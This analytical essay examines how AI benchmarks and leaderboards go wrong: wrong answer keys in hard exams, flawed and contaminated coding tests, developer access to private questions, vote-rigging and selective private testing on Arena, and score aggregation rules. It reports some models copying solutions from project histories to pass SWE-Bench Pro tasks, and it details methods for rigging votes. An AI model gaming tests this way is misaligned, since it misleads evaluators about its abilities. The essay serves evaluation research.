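### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

A question with a wrong key looks hard, because a model that answers it correctly seems to fail. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong keys. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190, and match none of the wrong keys. The filter therefore keeps 240 questions, and 50 of those, or 21%, have wrong keys. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys at the start and s is the share of sound questions that models solve,

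share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The problem gets worse as models improve. If they solve 95% of the sound questions instead of 80%, questions with wrong answer keys make up 51% of the surviving set.

About 19% of attempts passed HLE's filter. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, the filter multiplied the share of such questions by about 5.4, so an initial 3% would have become 16%. This is a rough estimate because contributors could revise a question and try again, and a model may sometimes match a wrong key by luck. A writer who keeps revising a question until the models fail may also succeed by making it ambiguous.

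This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The prizes attracted experts, but they also rewarded anyone whose question the models failed, and a writer who had made a mistake could produce such a question more easily than a careful writer could.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch these mistakes, but HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Checking a question that every leading model gets wrong will often take an expert longer than that.

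### The dispute over HLE's answers

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check HLE's chemistry and biology questions against published research. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

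HLE's organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%. They say the figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that settled the answer. The organisers therefore think a fair audit needs several reviewers and a chance for the question's author to reply.

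That is a good reason not to trust a single critic. The organisers' other explanations are less reassuring. They say some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify, but then the answer key depends on one person's word. They also say the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions is only the most plausible option, although they told reviewers that answers had to be objectively correct.

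A team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, later checked all 2,500 questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The corrected and unresolved questions make up 73% of the test, but not all of them had wrong answer keys. Many corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score, and many unresolved questions needed expertise the team didn't have.

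The paper's scores allow a better estimate. Correcting the questions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38.0 points on those whose wording or answer changed, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only test. The changed questions must therefore make up about 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of that test. Most other models' scores give nearly the same figure. Some changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answer keys could be lower, but the unresolved questions may contain more.

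| Who checked | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE's organisers | Sample of 200 from the public set | Experts disagreed with the key, after the author could reply | 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed, with several reviewers | About 18% |
| HLE's organisers | Same | At least one reviewer disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Answer wrong or misleading according to published research | About 29% |
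| Alibaba | Text-only questions | Wording or answer needed a change | About 26% (calculated from scores) |

The first estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way because the sample was small. The organisers had also audited 200 other questions before this audit and removed or revised similar ones.

The errors seem to have affected the models' scores more than their ranking. After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 39.0% to 46.8% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%, and they stayed in that order. But on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. If the models' overall scores had been closer, the errors could have changed which one ranked first.

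Alibaba's corrections aren't neutral either, since its own Qwen models were among those compared. The team also used models' answers to help find errors and suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the process may have shifted some answer keys towards answers that models tend to give.

Phan and colleagues have paid people to report errors in HLE, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they plan to update regularly with corrections and new questions.

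### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions, on November 24, 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The team wrote new questions, tried each one four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). They then built the final test's 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones.

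This filter also lets through every question with a wrong answer key, but the mistakes should be much easier to catch. Reviewers had to agree that each question was easy for people without special knowledge and that a model's failure would look absurd. Anyone checking a failure would therefore probably notice if the model was right and the key was wrong. An HLE reviewer can't rely on common knowledge to check a model's answer about an obscure molecule.

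The scores also suggest that few of the keys are wrong. The five best models matched the key on 96% to 98% of single attempts. If a good model always loses the point when the key is wrong, at most about 2% of the keys, or 11 prompts, can be wrong. This limit doesn't cover questions on which the key's author and the model made the same mistake. HLE's scores don't support a similar conclusion, because the best models were still missing half or more of its questions in early 2026.

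Google has published only about a fifth of the prompts. If these are typical of the whole test, and outsiders checked all 109 or so and found no wrong answer keys, then probably no more than 3% of the keys in the whole test would be wrong. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) also invites the public to submit questions that models still miss, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports $50,000 in prizes. The answers to those questions will need the same scrutiny, since contributors again have a reason to look for anything that models get "wrong".

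### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

Some test questions come from people who never meant to write a test. In SWE-bench, a model is given a real problem report from an open-source software project and has to fix the code. It succeeds if its fix passes the software tests written for the original fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

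OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
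| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests required a function with a specific name that wasn't in the instructions. The original programmer had chosen that name, so a model with an equally good fix would fail unless it guessed the name.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. Picking tasks this way concentrates flawed ones, just as HLE's filter concentrates wrong answer keys. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole test. If all the others were sound, a model with no inside knowledge would have trouble scoring much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

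The other problem was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it knew of an unstated requirement from a later version's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three recalled exact details of some task descriptions or fixes. This is good evidence that contamination was widespread among developers, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell how much it raised anyone's score.

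A developer can accidentally train its model on test material, because the tasks come from popular public code that it would want to train on anyway. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure, so it stopped reporting them and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic check flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27%, while a separate review by engineers found 249, or 34%.

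By then, the best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, where only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so it must have passed some broken ones. Some of these had tests that would accept an incomplete fix, and the model may have passed others by memorising solutions. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

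### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with contributions from outside mathematicians. Earlier models scored below 2%, but OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% in its first demonstration, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the benchmark and owns them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Mathematicians had written problems without knowing about this arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement.

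OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and no evidence has emerged that it trained on them. But access can help a developer even if it doesn't train on the answers. The developer could test several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, or see which kinds of mathematics to train it on. The Decoder reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, which Epoch was still developing.

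A 50-question holdout can show whether access to the other questions greatly inflated a model's score, but it can't reliably detect a small effect. A model that really solves 25% of such questions should get about 12 right, and one that solves 2% should get about one, so they would be easy to tell apart. But chance alone could put the first model's score anywhere from about 13% to 37%, so the holdout probably wouldn't reveal that access had raised a score from 18% to 25%.

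### The case for and against private tests

Keeping questions private makes it much harder for a developer to train on them, deliberately or by accident. Curators can also use private questions to check scores on public ones. Scale AI says in *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* that it will periodically use the exam's private set to measure how far models have overfitted to the public questions. A model's score of 60% on the public set and 45% on an equally hard private set would suggest overfitting.

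Keeping questions secret stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FutureHouse and Alibaba could correct HLE only because its organisers had published it. HLE's private questions went through a similar process and may well contain similar errors, but only the organisers can check.

Keeping answers secret also requires people to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answers when its own model was tested, and Google holds the hidden part of Humanity's First Exam while ranking Gemini against its rivals. Scale has supplied training data to AI companies, including Google, so some of the developers its tests rank are its customers. None of this shows that any of them cheated, but a private test is only as trustworthy as one organisation's internal controls, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

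Tests that a company keeps entirely private are the weakest evidence. Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without describing the tasks or how anyone had checked them. OpenAI also didn't report any rival's score on the test. The test may still help OpenAI's engineers, but it gives a buyer little reason to choose GPT-5.5.

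Each use of secret test questions can also expose them. When a curator tests a model through a company's online service, the questions go to that company's computers, where an employee could save them and work out the answers. The curator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but most leading developers don't release the weights this requires. The curator could also get a contract that forbids the company from keeping the questions, but would have trouble confirming that the company had complied.

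For most tests, I would favour a private set of questions large enough to detect moderate cheating and a random public sample for checking the answers. The organisation holding the private set would neither build models nor sell anything to their developers.

### Canary strings, new questions and audit trails

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a curator puts in a test's files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on a file that contained it. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the questions keep it. A canary string could not have protected SWE-bench, because the original code and fixes were already public without one. OpenAI also recommends password-protecting test files, which stops ordinary crawlers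 but not a person who downloads the questions and reposts them.

Replacing questions regularly is a stronger defence against contamination, because a model can't have trained on questions written after its training. Ganhotra gives the example of LiveCodeBench, which sorts coding problems by date. *JFinBench* (2026) draws on the latest Japanese financial certification exams. Another advantage of professional exams is that examiners write them for people and don't select questions because AI models fail them. But each new batch of questions needs checking, and it may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a curator has to retest older models before comparing scores.

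The grader can also skew a test, particularly if it is another AI model. The choice of grader made little difference in *JFinBench*, which had a second model regrade 128 answers from each model it tested. Overall scores changed by at most 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

Ganhotra thinks no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail. The trail would include what reviewers checked and removed, any requirements the instructions left out, the steps taken to prevent leaks, and a separate score on the questions that passed the audit. OpenAI fell short of this in its audits of the two coding tests, because it published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Zhai and colleagues did publish labels and corrections for individual HLE questions, so other researchers can dispute a particular answer rather than accept or reject the whole audit.

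Publishing a full audit trail for a private test would reveal its questions, but the test's curator could still publish the number of questions each contributor wrote, the error rate that outside reviewers found, and the names of everyone with access to the answers. Mathematicians asked to write questions for FrontierMath could have used those names when deciding whether to take part.

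## How public votes rank models

A leaderboard based on public votes depends on unvetted voters and on developers who choose which models to enter. It has no answer key that could contain errors or leak. The best-known one is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.

### From a vote to a rank

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees two answers without the names of the models that wrote them. Arena shows the names only after the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names is supposed to stop people from voting for a company instead of an answer. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but Arena doesn't count those votes in its public ranking.

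Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model, and converts the scores to points. A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Because some models appear in more battles than others, Arena reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the scores. It publishes its code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

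A high rank is valuable to a developer. The Next Web (2026) describes the leaderboard as the de facto scorecard for leading AI models. In January, LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users and annualised revenue of over $30 million. Revenue reached $100 million a year by June, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*. The revenue comes from paid evaluations for AI developers and other businesses, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models Arena also ranks. In its October announcement, quoted in ITHome's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, but its customers have an obvious interest in how it does that.

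### Rigging the vote

Hiding models' names from voters is weak protection against manipulation. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognise a target model by the words it used. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and classifiers that used only the length of an answer were right 63% to 78% of the time.

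The researchers then simulated a dishonest voter who votes for or against the target whenever it seems to be present and otherwise abstains. They added these votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones, so the simulation didn't affect the live leaderboard.

| Target model | Change in rank | Votes cast | Battles needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
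| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The voter needs so many battles because the site picks the models in each one. With about 130 models on the list, each appears in only about 1.5% of battles. Low-ranked models were easier to move, partly because they had fewer honest votes.

The published vote counts look too low, apparently because they leave out mistaken votes. The simulation assumes that the classifier wrongly detects the target 5% of the time, which would produce more than 2,000 mistaken votes in 45,000 battles, but the table lists only 696 votes. The number of battles is a better guide to the effort involved.

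A voter can also change the target's score through battles in which it doesn't appear, because the Bradley–Terry method fits all the scores together. Suppose models T and C have split 100 votes evenly, C and R have also split 100 votes evenly, and T and R have never been paired. All three get the same score. Somebody then adds 50 votes for C over R. C now leads R by 100 votes to 50, which puts its score ln 2, or about 0.69, ahead. Because T is still level with C, T also moves 0.69 ahead of R without receiving a new vote.

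Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated a voter who tries to identify both models in every battle and then picks the result that most helps a target model. About 27,000 new votes cast this way raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, compared with one place when the new votes were honest. Because this voter uses nearly every battle, the 27,000 votes can be compared with the battles in the table above.

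In another test, the voter knew which models had written the answers and cast 20,000 votes. The target model, which started 92nd, rose five or six places even when it never appeared in a battle. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic version with 25 models and a classifier that identified the right one about 79% of the time. Target models rose about five places on average if the voter had the past votes, and about three if the voter had only the public scores. Arena's open data, which is useful to auditors, would therefore also help someone rig the ranking.

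Most of these targets were middling or weak models. Results from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest that moving a model several places near the top takes far more work.

### Making rigging more expensive

Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and software to detect suspicious users. It also discarded votes if a model revealed its name. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers to add more defences, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Arena told them it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

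The researchers estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

where N is the number of battles or votes, m is the most that one account can make without being blocked, and the three c terms are the costs of an account, of each action and of the classifier. The brackets around N/m mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier.

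Logins make each account more expensive, and rate limits force an attacker to use more accounts. If each account were limited to 100 battles, an attack that needed 45,000 battles would take 450 accounts. Refusing repeated prompts should also raise the attacker's costs. The researchers estimated that preparing a new prompt and its classifier costs about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so an attacker might not have to pay that for every new prompt.

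Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from ordinary users' votes. This catches somebody who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not somebody who follows the public ranking in those battles. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who votes according to them stands out, but this also gives honest readers a less accurate ranking.

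Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for unlikely winners, but the target model still rose six or seven places even when they threw out every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. A filter this strict would also skew a ranking based on honest votes, because it removes real upsets and makes the favourites look stronger than they are.

None of these defences would stop an attacker who pays many real people to vote. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues think it is almost impossible to keep out an attacker with enough money, and aim only to make the attack expensive.

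### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A close ranking can depend on a handful of votes even if everybody votes honestly. Researchers find those votes with influence functions, which estimate the effect of slightly changing one vote's weight. For a Bradley–Terry ranking, the formula is

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹g

Here θ is the list of scores and w is the weight of one vote, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if the curator removes it. The gradient g measures how strongly that vote pulls on the scores, and the Hessian H measures how firmly all the votes together hold them in place.

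If the first of two models has won 55 of their 100 matches, the gap between their scores is about 0.201. H is 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75, and g is −0.45 for each of the first model's wins, so dθ/dw is 0.45/24.75, or about 0.018. Removing one win should reduce the gap by about 0.018, which is very close to the true change. By this estimate, reversing the order would take 12 removals, but 11 are enough because each removal makes the remaining votes slightly more influential. Researchers therefore use the formula to choose which votes to remove, then recalculate the scores without them.

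Surprising results have a larger g, so they matter more. Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In the two removed votes, the version that rose from second place had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

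In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues built on that study by also reversing and adding votes. The table shows how many vote changes were enough to replace the top model in each study.

| Collection | Votes | Removed (Jenny Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
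| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two studies' results sometimes differ widely, perhaps because they handled ties differently. Both used approximate searches, so a smaller set of votes might also have worked.

MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 2.7% of the votes or reversing 1.4%. Jenny Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions may explain this. But MT-Bench also compared only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would make any ranking more stable, whoever voted.

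Confidence intervals give a better idea of how much these changes matter. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing one vote made the 22nd and 23rd models on Chatbot Arena swap places. It took 12 reversals to put the lower model far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across the boundaries they tested in different rankings, separating the intervals took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping the models.

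A swap caused by one vote shouldn't mislead readers who treat models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. But 12 votes are only 0.02% of the total. The intervals account for chance in which votes come in, but not for someone choosing the most influential ones.

The company that runs a leaderboard can also change the rankings by retiring a model. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank and one moved 10 places. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

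### What a real voter could do

A real voter can't delete or reverse other people's votes, as researchers can with a finished collection, and has to act before knowing what the remaining votes will be.

A voter can add votes, though, and nine added votes were enough to change the top model in Oyarhoseini and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data. But the researchers chose which models to pair. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs. If the site paired them at random, a voter would need about 18,000 battles on average to cast nine votes on one particular pair. Using other helpful pairs would take fewer battles but more votes.

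Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a test in which pairs arrived one at a time. Their method took about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen boundary, compared with about 92 for Min and colleagues' method. This test is closer to what a real voter faces, but the simulated voter still knew which models had written the answers and could work out the effect of each vote.

The live leaderboard also has far more votes than the 57,477 in this dataset, so each vote has less effect. The rigging simulations, which used 1.7 million votes, are a better guide to what a dishonest voter could do. They suggest changing the top places would take not two or three votes but hundreds or thousands, and tens of thousands of battles.

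### Choosing the best of many private tests

A developer can raise its rank without any false votes by testing many models and publishing only the best score. The 2024 policy of LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, allowed this by letting developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, receive the scores privately and withdraw models whenever they liked (LMSYS, 2024).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, used private testing the most. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

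Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each one's measured score is its true score plus a random error, so the variant with the most favorable error gets the highest score. If the errors are normally distributed, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Publishing only that score breaks the Bradley–Terry method's assumption that the votes are a fair sample of how the model performs.

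The standard error is roughly 347/√n points for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are well established. This gives the following estimates for equally good variants:

| Variants tested | Expected excess in the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 points | 4 points |
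| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a much larger effect, about 100 points from testing only ten variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

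LMArena is right about how much luck can add to a score. Picking the best of ten variants would gain 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone would spread the scores that widely only if each variant had about 30 votes. With thousands of votes each, most of that spread, and so most of the gain, would have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

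Singh and colleagues also entered identical models on the real leaderboard and got different scores, 1,069 and 1,054 in the example LMArena cites. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. But a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one still gains 15 points from that noise, which the reply does not address.

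Private testing also gives developers data. LMSYS offered them a sample of up to 20% of the votes from their tests, and Arena still shares conversations from tests of unreleased models. A company that enters more variants can therefore get more training data. Singh and colleagues reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by up to 112%. LMArena points out that this result came from Arena-Hard, a separate test with 500 questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

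The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. LMArena says any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear. The Decoder notes that Cohere, which led the study, develops models itself and may be at a disadvantage if the leaderboard favours larger companies. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

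### What Arena changed

A private test can also mislead people if the developer releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry turned out to be a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. Arena added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

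After *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out, LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. By September 2025, LMArena had dropped the ten-model condition. If a score includes votes from before the model's release, LMArena now marks it as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but doesn't specify how many that is.

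New votes reduce the effect of luck on a variant's score. If the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants starts with 1,000 votes and a score 22 points too high, another 2,000 votes reduce the expected excess to about 7 points. Leaving the original 1,000 votes out of the final score would remove the expected excess entirely, but Arena doesn't state in its policy that it does this.

Arena also has stricter rules for a model that joins the leaderboard shortly before its official release. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) requires the developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Developers can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, even if the early votes are bad.

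Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants, see their scores privately and withdraw any variants they don't want. Its policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tested, although readers would need that number to estimate how much of a new model's score might be luck.

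## How scores on many tests are combined into one ranking

Arena ranks models by people's votes, but many other leaderboards combine scores from a set of tests. The rule for combining them can determine which model ranks first, even when nobody disputes the scores. Researchers often study these rules as voting systems, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates.

### Five rules and four winners

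The arithmetic mean is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of tests, and the median is its middle score. Three other rules use only the order of the models on each test. Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on a test, averaged over all the tests. A Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test, so it ranks models in the same order as mean win rate if there are no ties. Pairwise majority compares models two at a time, and the one that scores higher on more tests wins. In voting theory, a candidate that beats every rival this way is called a Condorcet winner.

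In this invented example, four models take five tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean | Median | Borda points | Rivals beaten by majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 72 | 69 | 59 | 91 | 49 | 68 | 69 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 71 | 70 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 74 | 73 | 60 | 48 | 50 | 61 | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 49 | 72 | 62 | 50 | 52 | 57 | 52 | 9 | 3 |

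A has the highest mean, B has the highest median, C wins the Borda count (with a mean win rate of 67%), and D beats each rival on three of the five tests. Without test 4, A would have only the third-highest mean.

Ten points often don't mean the same thing on every test, which makes a plain average misleading. A test on which models' scores range from 10 to 90 affects the average far more than one on which they range from 60 to 65. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that popular suites of language tests average scores from quite different metrics, and proposes voting rules instead.

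### What voting theory says about manipulation

The limit on strategyproof training with labellers' ratings is based on a voting theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings, where voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, one fixed voter always decides the result.

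The theorem shows only that some voter could gain by lying in some situation. It doesn't establish how often such situations arise or how hard it is to work out which lie to tell. It also assumes that voters have preferences about who wins, which tests don't have. The threat to a leaderboard comes from an outsider who changes the votes. If one test decided the whole ranking, a developer would need to train on only that test.

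### Training on a test as bribery

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. They treat this contamination as shift bribery, a problem in which somebody pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings without changing the order of the others. Training a model on a test's questions likewise moves it up that test's ranking and leaves its rivals in order. The researchers prove that the two problems are identical for any rule that uses only rankings and never lowers a model's place because it did better on a test. They assume that each test has a fixed cost, however far the model rises on it.

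Under the arithmetic mean, the developer's best plan is simple: train on the tests with the most room for improvement. Let m be the number of tests, Δ the gap between the model's mean and the leader's, and G₁, G₂ and so on the possible gains, largest first. The developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m · Δ

In the example, B's mean is 8 points below A's, a gap of 40 points over five tests. A perfect score on test 4 would add 58 points to B's total, so changing that one score would put B ahead of A.

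Choosing the tests is harder under a Borda count, because the same set of tests has to put the model ahead of every rival. B has 5 points and C has 10. If B came first on test 4, it would gain three points and each rival would lose one, but C would still lead by 9 to 8. If B also came first on test 5, it would win by 11 to 8.

With dozens of tests and thousands of rivals, training on a test may help against one rival but do little against another. The problem is NP-hard under a Borda count, which means no known method always finds the set of tests that needs the least training effort without the computation growing explosively in the worst cases. Gordienko and colleagues prove this by showing that any shift-bribery problem under a Borda count, already known to be NP-hard, can be rewritten as a training problem in which the effort matches the cost of the bribes.

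This gives leaderboards little protection in practice. Real test suites are small enough for standard optimisation software to solve, and Gordienko and colleagues used it to find exact answers for thousands of models. A developer also doesn't need to find the cheapest set of tests, because any set it can afford will do.

### How many tests it takes

The researchers used results from two suites. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each model, they found the smallest number of tests it would have to train on to rank first, assuming it would get a perfect score on each of those tests. The table gives the median across models.

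| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |

Mean win rate does so well mainly because the leader is already close to the maximum. Suppose a middling model beats 50% of its rivals on each test and the leader beats 95%. Even if the middling model came first on every test it trained on, it would have to train on about 90% of the tests to catch up. If the ranking used the arithmetic mean of scores instead, and the two models averaged 50 and 70 points, the middling model would need perfect scores on only 40% of the tests, because 100 is far above the leader's average.

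So the result for the arithmetic mean depends heavily on assuming perfect scores. If training raised the middling model to only 80 points on each chosen test, it would need 67% of the tests instead of 40%. The figure for mean win rate would hardly change, as long as the model still beat nearly every rival with 80 points.

The medians also describe typical models, most of which have no realistic chance of coming first. For models near the top, the choice of rule seems to matter less. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could put about 44 models (0.98%) first under the arithmetic mean, about 22 (0.49%) under mean win rate and about 15 (0.33%) under pairwise majority. The last two figures are too close to say which rule is better. On MMLU, only one of the 22 models could reach first place this way under either mean win rate or pairwise majority, and that must be the model that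 was already first.

### When one test affects another

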